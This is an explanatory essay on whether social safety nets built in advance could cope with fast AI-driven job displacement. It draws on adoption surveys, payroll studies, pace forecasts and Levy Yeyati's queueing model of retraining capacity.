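# Can social institutions built in advance make an AI-driven transition safe, or would fast deployment overwhelm any safety net?

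## What is the dispute, and what would a safe transition mean?

An AI-driven transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a small share of paid work to doing a large share or nearly all of it. Most households live mainly from wages, so this change would leave many people needing another income, other work, or both. Governments already run programmes for such people. The dispute is whether better programmes, built in advance, could make the transition safe, or whether a fast enough transition would overwhelm anything a government could feasibly build. Those who expect the programmes to fail usually conclude that governments must slow the deployment of AI.

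None of this depends on AI systems going wrong. *The case for AI adaptation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and research), assumes that AI does what its makers want and that they deploy it with good intentions. Its author still expects an "uncanny valley" between the arrival of such systems and the time when their benefits reach everyone, and worries most about people in countries that neither build the technology nor have much say over it. The post proposes "adaptation", a term from climate policy, where planners take some warming as given and prepare for it.

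A reader, samjm, liked the post but wrote that going from 20% of tasks automatable to 100% over 50 years would be far less disruptive than doing it in 3 years. In the fast case, samjm thought, probably no safety net could cope with the social, political and economic upheaval. Alongside the work on safety nets, samjm therefore wanted research on the best speed of deployment and on how to hold AI labs to it. The short comment offers no evidence, but it is a good place to start because it keeps the amount of automation the same and changes only the time.

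### From tasks to jobs

Both paths cover 80 percentage points, but the 3-year path averages about 27 points a year, nearly seventeen times the 1.6 points a year of the 50-year path.

The percentages in the comment describe what AI is able to do, so the 27% figure does not mean that 27% of workers would lose their jobs each year. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. First AI could do a task, then a firm adopts the technology, then the firm gives it that task, and only then might the firm employ fewer people.

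Jobs also consist of many tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed to language models. It also cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, which analysed occupations task by task and put only 9–14% of jobs across rich countries at high risk. Both findings predate today's AI and they measure different things, so neither can serve as a forecast. They do illustrate how large the gap can be between a job having some exposed tasks and a job that could disappear. Even exposure is hard to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports a comparison of five exposure measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The measures differed most for the jobs most often called endangered, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

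The effect on jobs also depends on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. A new checkout gives customers little reason to buy more groceries, so three jobs are lost. In radiology, by contrast, the economics writer Noah Smith recalls in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that hiring and salaries boomed after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years.

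A rough calculation shows how speed affects this. Suppose AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it, tasks are counted by the working time they need, and people do everything else at their old pace. At 20% automation, people still do 80 of every 100 hours that production once took. At 60%, halfway along samjm's path, they do 40, so employment holds up only if output has doubled. On the 50-year path, output has 25 years to double, which takes growth of 2.8% a year, fast for a rich country but not implausible. On the 3-year path, it has 18 months, which takes growth of about 59% a year. New kinds of human work or shorter hours would lower both figures. But by 90% automation, output would have to be eight times its level at 20%, and at 100% no amount of growth would be enough. The gap between tasks and jobs therefore protects workers well early in a transition but poorly near its end,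 when most remaining jobs are those that customers or the law reserve for humans.

Even if AI improves steadily, its effects on workers may not be steady. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of interdependent steps, in which a firm may automate a whole chain at once. An occupation could change little for years and then suddenly lose much of its work.

### The institutions at issue

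Displacement is the loss of a job, or of most of its pay, because a machine now does the work. A gradual transition spreads displacement over decades, while an abrupt one compresses it into a few years. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a version of each in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* In his gradual scenario, some occupations shrink and others appear, students and workers adjust their training, and real wages rise. In his rapid scenario, a "jobless boom", output soars, layoffs spread, and a large part of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Barr thought the research at the time fitted the gradual scenario better, but he did not rule out the rapid one.

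A safety net, in the usual sense, consists of public programmes that replace income or help people back to work. The argument about AI takes in rather more than that:

- Income replacement. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, and who qualify, a fraction of their past wage for a limited time. A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum, whatever their work or income.
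- Help into new work. This covers retraining and job placement, and also wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who accept a new job at a lower wage.
- Shared ownership of capital. If more of the income from production goes to the owners of machines, citizens could own part of the machines, individually or through a public fund.
- Control of deployment speed. A pacing policy is a tax, rule or agreement meant to slow or sequence the deployment of AI.

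These measures serve different purposes. Unemployment insurance and retraining help people reach their next job, so they lose much of their purpose if there isn't one. A basic income or a share in a public fund can keep paying people who never work again, but somebody has to finance it for as long as the payments last. Pacing policy reduces the number of people who need help at the same time, but gives displaced people nothing directly.

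### Three meanings of "safe"

People who disagree about whether a transition can be safe often have different outcomes in mind. The least demanding is that incomes hold up, meaning that nobody who loses work to a machine falls into poverty and the gains reach more than a few owners. This is the outcome cash programmes are best at producing, at least within one country. *The case for AI adaptation* notes that most national programmes cover only their own country, while displacement can cross borders.

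A more demanding standard is that people find a place in the economy, meaning work or another role in which others depend on what they do. Generous transfers could meet the income standard and fail this one completely. In Barr's jobless boom, even if the government shared out the proceeds, there would still be a large group of citizens whom no employer wanted.

The most demanding standard is that citizens keep control of their governments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, had something similar in mind when he called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). Money alone does not secure this control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which the labour share, the part of national income paid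 to workers, drifts towards zero while people stay well off through investments, redistribution or a basic income. Output grows and ordinary statistics look healthy, but people have less and less influence over what the economy produces and for whom.

The three standards also affect one another. *Alignment is not all you need* compares a highly automated country to one that depends on oil. Where wealth comes from a resource instead of people's productivity, institutions tend to be poor and inequality high. Such a state might have little incentive to keep paying a basic income, so a loss of political control could later end the income guarantee. Conversely, hardship among displaced workers can set off a political backlash.

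### Where people stand

One group thinks preparation can be enough. *Forging a new AGI social contract*, for example, argues that bad outcomes follow from institutional choices, and that governments can avoid them by reforming taxation, redistribution and corporate governance before the full impact arrives. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.) In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for preparation on practical grounds, because controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and obstructs good uses along with bad ones. They want adaptation to complement control, which is a weaker claim than saying adaptation would be enough.

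Others hold that speed defeats preparation, as samjm does for the 3-year case. Levy Yeyati (2026) has since modelled this idea formally in *Too fast to adjust*, keeping the eventual amount of automation fixed and varying only its pace. The results depend on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can move into new work each year. This capacity depends on instructors, training places, counselling and time, which governments and firms can add only gradually. If workers are displaced twice as fast, the queue for help grows, and some people give up and leave the labour force. But a slower transition also delays productivity gains, and the model weighs the two effects against each other, so slower is not always better. samjm's conclusion also requires the premise that governments can slow deployment without unacceptable losses.

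A third view is that diffusion will be slow enough for ordinary adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The argument depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology, which can lag far behind what the technology can do. Tawil cites the redesign of factories around electricity, which took more than forty years. Narayanan's advice to policymakers is nearly the opposite of a pacing policy: "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, he and Kapoor discuss ways of building resilience without exceptional restrictions. This is mainly a disagreement about forecasts. Someone can expect the transition to take decades and also believe that a 3-year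 transition would overwhelm every existing programme. Tawil also notes that adoption might be slow at first and speed up abruptly after a research breakthrough, so the forecast could hold for a while and then fail.

The last position is the least concerned with speed. If people have influence because employers need their labour and states need the taxes on it, a slow transition removes that influence as surely as a quick one, and may attract less notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the main source for this worry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises that paper and similar accounts, and identifies their shared assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. For someone who accepts the worry, a 50-year transition is better than a 3-year one only if people use the extra time to secure their political position by some means other than work.

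### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 leading economists publicly took up a question that had been discussed in forums and working papers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a short statement organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on July 13. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000.

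The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the economic transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it toward complementing people.

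The range of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, former officials such as Gina Raimondo, and Daron Acemoglu, long a sceptic of large claims about AI and productivity. AI companies are also close to the project. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek is on leave from his university to head Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

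The signatories' agreement is limited. The statement proposes no tax, benefit, limit on deployment speed or other policy. Axios attributes its broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". Korinek said in the Stanford release that societies cannot improvise their institutions in the middle of the transformation, which is a reason to start early. Whether institutions started early would hold up in a transition of a few years is a separate question, and an economist could sign the statement while believing either answer.

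Some economists objected even to this much. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act before they have any idea what they are doing, and was glad that nobody had "steered" the steam engine. Smith declined to sign because he did not want to endorse proposals he had not seen. He also thinks steering is close to impossible, because neither inventors nor expert panels can know whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or make them more valuable. Acemoglu, who helped revise the text, supports steering. Explaining why he signed, he wrote that the present pursuit of AGI is in effect an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that redirecting it should come first.

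Smith's objection is strong against choosing in advance which kinds of AI to encourage, but much weaker against a safety net. An unemployment office does not have to predict which occupations will shrink, because it pays people after they have lost their jobs. It does need the money and staff to handle however many people arrive at once, and that number depends heavily on how fast the transition goes.

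## How fast could the transition be, and how fast is it moving now?

The pace of a transition depends on how quickly AI's capabilities improve, how quickly firms adopt it, and how quickly workers are displaced as a result. In late 2026, AI is improving fast, firms are adopting it at a moderate pace, and national statistics show little sign of displacement. People who expect the transition to take a few years and people who expect it to take decades can both accept this description, but they disagree about how long adoption and displacement can lag behind AI's capabilities.

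### What holds each speed back

How fast AI capabilities improve depends on computing power, electricity, data and research, and any of these could run short. Tawil reports doubts about whether power supplies and training data can keep up, but he also cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that developers will keep increasing these inputs at a similar pace through 2030. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds.

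The best-known case for slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which relies on a distinction between capability and reliability. They define a reliable system as one that behaves consistently from run to run, withstands small disturbances, fails predictably and respects safety constraints. In their tests, according to Tawil, OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier, though capabilities had advanced rapidly. Even if a model gets 99% of its answers right, a person may have to check all of them if nobody knows which 1% are wrong. Unreliability is part of the reason self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

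Even a reliable AI system takes time to fit into an organisation. Company data are often spread across dozens of old, incompatible programs. Managers have to decide who is responsible for the system's work, and security staff have to fix the weaknesses it introduces. It may be unclear who is liable for mistakes, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what software may do. Physical work adds another delay because it needs robots as well as models. Some observers therefore expect adoption to take years or decades even where the technology works.

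Displacement can also lag behind adoption. A firm that saves labour with AI can produce more, give its staff other tasks, or shrink slowly by leaving vacancies unfilled. Tawil cites a study suggesting that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products.

### What could release the brakes

Much of the cost of adopting AI comes from fitting it into workplaces designed for people. An agent that could use the same software as an employee, read the same messages and ask colleagues when unsure would take far less work to fit in. Some researchers call such an agent a "drop-in remote worker".

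New firms can also avoid the refitting by building around AI from the start, as some are now trying to do in law, banking and insurance. Tawil describes an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School in which start-ups randomly chosen to receive training on uses of AI earned 1.9 times the revenue of those that were not. Young companies have little to reorganise, so the result is weak evidence of how an established bank would do with the same training. But workers at an established firm can lose their jobs even if it never adopts AI successfully, because its customers may move to a new firm with few employees.

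Competition does less to remove legal barriers, since a new law firm needs licensed lawyers too. It also cannot supply robots immediately. A rapid transition would therefore probably reach office work in lightly regulated industries well before hospitals or building sites.

### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts opinion into three camps according to their answers to two questions.

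| Camp | When will AI do many work tasks reliably? | How strongly will new jobs appear? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5–10 years | Weakly | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Anton Korinek |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderately | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Views vary | Strongly | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist; David Autor, economist |

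The alarmed and the patient disagree mostly about the first question, and in early 2026 each side could point to a test of AI on realistic work. GDPval, built by OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take experienced professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than the professionals' answers 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that would take a person several days, and the best system matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. One plausible reading is that AI handled well-specified pieces of work much better than whole projects. But developers have released stronger models since these March 2026 scores, so the low Remote Labor Index score is poor evidence about what AI can do now.

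People excited about AI can accept all of the alarmed side's claims about capability and adoption and still expect little lasting displacement. They argue that cheaper services leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, that jobs shift towards tasks AI cannot do, and that AI makes new kinds of business possible. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is close to limitless, but he describes good outcomes for workers as possible, not assured. All three mechanisms, like the gap between tasks and jobs, protect workers less towards the end of a transition.

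Tawil notes that the camps could each be right at different times. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) centres its argument on this idea. In its first phase, AI resembles earlier automation but moves faster, with some occupations shrinking and people moving to other work. In the second, AI systems complete whole streams of work, and the effect on employment is "delayed but rapidly accelerating". Eventually machines do most economically valuable work, and the economy has to be reorganised accordingly. The phases may overlap, with some industries well ahead of others.

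The roadmap gives no way to tell when one phase will end, and its claim that the first phase is close to inevitable is more an intuition than a finding. But the idea matters for interpreting evidence, because if the patient view is right about the 2020s and the alarmed view is right about the 2030s, good data from the 2020s will support the patient view until its forecast fails.

### The forecast of a short transition

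The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects the change to come much sooner than that. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

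Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Lifland and colleagues translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2-fold.

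The forecasters checked the result in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is less convincing because the methods draw on overlapping evidence about a few companies, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

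The group's record suggests caution about exact dates, but it gives little support to the idea that its members habitually exaggerate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening. Less than three months before the large change in November, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to the speed-up the group now infers. A model that underestimated the speed-up so badly could also overestimate future progress.

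The forecast also covers only AI's capabilities. An AI that could do every office job would still take time to deploy, and the forecast includes no comparable prediction for robots. In a survey that Tawil quotes, academic economists likewise expected, on average, that AI would improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes".

Adding the usual decades of adoption to the AI Futures dates would be a mistake, though, because part of the historical delay came from a shortage of people who could redesign work around a new technology. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks could do much of that redesign, including moving data out of old systems and checking other models' output. Liability law, licensing, physical constraints and customers who prefer people would still slow adoption. How much each of these factors contributes to the delay may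 be the most important unknown in forecasting the transition, and no survey of present-day firms can measure it directly.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular series on AI adoption. It surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% reported using AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18%. The jump reflects the broader question rather than a surge in use, so the figures before and after the change are not comparable.

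On the broader question, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026, according to Census data reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, roughly eight percentage points a year, half of US businesses would be using AI by late 2029. Large firms are further along. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

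Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, whose customers may not be representative of US businesses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, so we can't assume that the true share of firms using AI lies between their figures.

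None of these percentages measures how much work AI is doing. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents both count as users. The second firm could use ten times as much AI without changing the adoption rate.

### How much displacement there has been

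Employers report little effect from AI so far. Tabarrok reports that in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a reduction. The answers two years earlier were almost the same, even though far fewer firms were using AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

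Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also few by national standards. Goldman Sachs analysts count 208,000 since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. October was well below the average of about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Neither figure is a clean measure of AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count leaves out vacancies they never fill. The people laid off are also unlikely to be the ones who get the construction jobs.

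The US jobs report for November 2026 was weaker than its headline unemployment rate suggested. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0%, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", since nearly everyone who wanted work had it. The figures don't show how many of those who left had given up looking for work, and ageing or lower immigration would also shrink the labour force.

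#### The young workers in the payroll data

Payroll records give the clearest sign of change. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford track employment by age and occupation at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the analysis monthly on its *Canaries dashboard*, which covers about 25,000 firms with five years of continuous records. These firms had 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

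*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists' August 2026 revision of the study still found no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has fallen among young software developers and customer service representatives, but has grown among older workers in the same occupations.

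The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, not the share of these jobs that AI eliminated, and part of it could come from growth in the less exposed group. The pattern remains when the economists leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, which counts against the most obvious alternative explanations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists do not claim to have established that AI caused it.

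Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees to avoid mistaking a general slump for an effect of AI. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump relative to earlier summers or rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that these graduates might face their highest unemployment rate in years, but they did not.

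The two studies can both be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is missing from the exposed occupations but was never unemployed. If this is common, the early harm from AI would be worse jobs rather than unemployment, and it would not show up in the unemployment rate.

### How much a calm labour market can tell us

Even if AI caused the entire payroll gap, ordinary changes in hiring could easily hide it in economy-wide figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022. If all of them had worked in highly exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would equal about 1.4% of employment. Many did not, so the real figure is probably below 1%, spread over more than three years.

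Another reason for caution is that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). AI Frontiers cites research that found up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. In good times a firm can learn to manage with fewer people while keeping its current staff. When sales fall, it cuts the jobs it no longer needs and does not refill them in the recovery. Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Some displacement may therefore only be delayed. But the job market would look the same so far if no wave of layoffs were coming, so it would take a recession to test the claim.

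The growth rate of displacement also matters. Suppose AI displaces 0.1% of workers in the first year and that share doubles every year. Over the first four years, 1.5% of workers would lose their jobs to AI, which a healthy labour market could absorb almost unnoticed. Over the next four years, another 24% would lose theirs. Anyone tracking only the level of displacement would have little warning, so it makes more sense to check whether displacement is accelerating.

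The available data do not show the transition accelerating. If the payroll gap for young workers was near zero when ChatGPT came out, it grew by between five and six percentage points a year until July 2025 and by between four and five over the following year. Business adoption has also risen steadily. This is evidence against the view that an abrupt transition was already under way by mid-2026, but it is only weak evidence about 2028, because the AI Futures forecast depends on systems that do not exist yet. Both that forecast and the normal-technology account predict a fairly calm labour market in 2026, so seeing a calm market gives little reason to prefer either.

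For better early signs, Tawil suggests tracking how reliably AI completes real work, how heavily the earliest adopters use it, and whether wages and output in the most affected jobs indicate that it is helping workers or replacing them. The Census question measures none of this because businesses can answer only yes or no. AI developers and payroll companies hold much of the missing data, and Tawil proposes that the US Department of Labor explore partnerships with them to publish more of it.

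## Why does the same amount of automation do more harm when it comes faster?

If displacement does accelerate, the number of people looking for new work could grow much faster than the number who find it. This is the simplest reason to expect, as samjm did, that a 3-year transition would do more harm than a 50-year one with the same end point. Other reasons are that workers' skills may suit only jobs that AI is also taking over, and that the supply of machines affects how much human work is worth.

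### A queue for new work

In Levy Yeyati's model, AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow while few firms use the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again as the last firms switch. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual change that has already happened, adoption grows each year by

speed × *a* × (1 − *a*).

Multiplying this by 35% gives the share of the workforce that loses its work in a year. Because *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half, where it equals one quarter, displacement peaks at

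(eventual automated share × speed) / 4.

The main comparison is between adoption speeds of 0.30 and 1. Starting from 10% adoption, both paths eventually displace 31.5% of the workforce. At a speed of 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and displacement peaks at 0.35 × 0.30 / 4, or about 2.6% of the workforce a year. At a speed of 1, that takes 4.4 years, and displacement peaks at 8.75% a year.

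Displaced workers join a queue, in which they retrain, gather credentials and look for jobs. The number who complete a move into new work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the economy's yearly adjustment capacity. The remaining symbol, ρ, is the rate at which people would move if the queue were nearly empty. Levy Yeyati takes a value of 1.26 a year from US training records, which implies an average wait of about nine and a half months. While the queue is short, M is close to ρU, so doubling the queue nearly doubles the number of moves. When it is long, M approaches Z, and extra people only lengthen the wait.

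Suppose capacity is 2.625% of the workforce a year, the reference value in the model, which equals peak displacement on the slower path. With 2% of the workforce in the queue, ρU/Z is 0.96, and 1.62% of the workforce completes a move each year. Dividing the queue by the yearly moves gives an average wait of about 1.2 years. With 10% in the queue, moves rise only to 2.60% a year and the wait grows to about 3.8 years. (Both figures hold the queue at a constant length and ignore people who give up.)

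The slower and faster transitions both displace 28% of the workforce as adoption goes from 10% to 90%. The slower one takes 14.6 years, in which the economy could move up to 38% of the workforce into new work, but the faster one takes 4.4 years, in which it could move at most 11.5%. So when adoption reaches 90% in the faster transition, at least 16.5% of the workforce must still be waiting for new work or have stopped trying to find it.

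### Giving up

People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement. In the model, they take it if it is worth more to them than staying in the queue. A faster transition makes staying less attractive because the wait is longer and because many people finish retraining at around the same time, which pushes down wages in the jobs they enter.

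Levy Yeyati used US data to estimate how readily people give up looking for work. Among displaced workers in a January 2024 survey who were no longer looking, about 8% had left the labour force and the rest had found jobs, after adjusting for age. In separate evidence from 2007–11, about 9.3% of people unemployed for at least six months left the labour force each month. Ten extra weeks of potential benefits lowered that figure by about half a percentage point, so people do respond to how worthwhile it is to keep looking.

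He set the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave the workforce for good on the slower path. On the faster path, 26% do. The permanent loss rises from about 2.5% of the whole workforce to about 8.2%, although AI ends up doing the same work on both paths.

The word "permanent" needs some caution, because the survey recorded people's situation at one moment and some of those who had left may have gone back to work later. Levy Yeyati also had to assume what share of withdrawals last, and chose one quarter. Values from 15% to 35% give similar welfare results once he refits the model, so the 8% starting point is a greater weakness than this assumption.

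### What a faster transition has to deliver

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that for these earlier gains to offset the costs, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by 12.0% if only market output counts, or by 7.2% if welfare does. These are one-off increases in the level of productivity, not yearly growth rates.

Of the 12.0%, 8.1 percentage points make up for the work of people who leave the labour force, and 3.8 for time spent in the queue. The welfare figure is lower because people get some value from time outside work. An experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours put this value at 58% of earnings. Counting it reduces the loss from exits to 3.4 points but leaves the loss from waiting unchanged, since Levy Yeyati doesn't treat months of searching and retraining as leisure.

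Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain: 1.4%, based on how much time workers reported saving, and 4.1% and 9.4%, from low and high projections by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At the reference capacity, only the 9.4% gain would justify the faster path on welfare grounds, and none of the three would justify it on output grounds.

None of the three studies assumed that AI would take over 35% of all work. If 65 people could produce what 100 did before, output per worker would rise by 54% before subtracting the cost of the machines, far above either threshold. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that no study estimates the productivity gain and the automated share together. The model is therefore better evidence that speed does harm than that the harm outweighs the benefit.

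Breaking even also refers only to totals. The welfare measure gives no extra weight to losses that fall on displaced workers, so a 10% productivity gain would count as breaking even even though more than three times as many of them had left work for good. Whether those workers shared in the gain would depend on taxes and transfers, which the calculation leaves out.

### The cost to everyone else in the queue

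Each person who joins a crowded queue slows it down for the others. At the reference capacity, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs 2.51 years of average earnings, of which 1.22 come from that worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effect on others in the queue.

Five years later, the loss to others is only 0.46 years, down from 1.29. Levy Yeyati gives later losses less weight, discounting them by 4% a year, but that alone would reduce the loss only to about 1.06 years. Most of the drop therefore comes from a less crowded queue.

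A firm deciding when to automate has no reason to consider this cost. Even if it fully compensated the people it laid off, it would not compensate other workers whose retraining took longer as a result. Some firms will therefore automate at the busiest time, even though society would gain if they waited. This is a standard economic argument for a tax that slows automation.

### Why capacity matters most before the transition

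Capacity changes these results a lot, but not always in the expected direction. The table shows the productivity gain that would justify moving from the 14.6-year path to the 4.4-year path.

| Capacity (% of workforce a year) | Gain needed, welfare | Gain needed, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

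In the table, the required gain rises as capacity shrinks, then falls again. It falls because the slower path becomes more harmful too. When capacity is 1.31%, 24.4% of displaced workers already leave for good on the slower path, compared with 45.3% on the faster one. With even less capacity, so many leave on the slower path that speeding up the transition does less additional harm.

Delay may not be a substitute for preparation. By the same formula, even a transition that took 50 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption would displace about 0.8% of the workforce a year at its peak, more than an economy with a capacity of 0.44% could handle.

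In this model, expanding capacity during a fast transition helps much less than having it in place at the start. If capacity grows by 5% a year from the reference level, the welfare bar falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%, whereas starting with twice the capacity lowers it to 3.4%. After 4.4 years of 5% growth, capacity would be only about a quarter larger, and most of the displacement would be over.

Nobody knows where real economies belong in the table, because capacity hasn't been measured. Levy Yeyati calls this the main empirical limitation of his work. The federal programme that supplied his completion rate trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but people also find work in many other ways. He also assumed the shape of the queueing formula, though an alternative gives a similar welfare bar of 7.4%.

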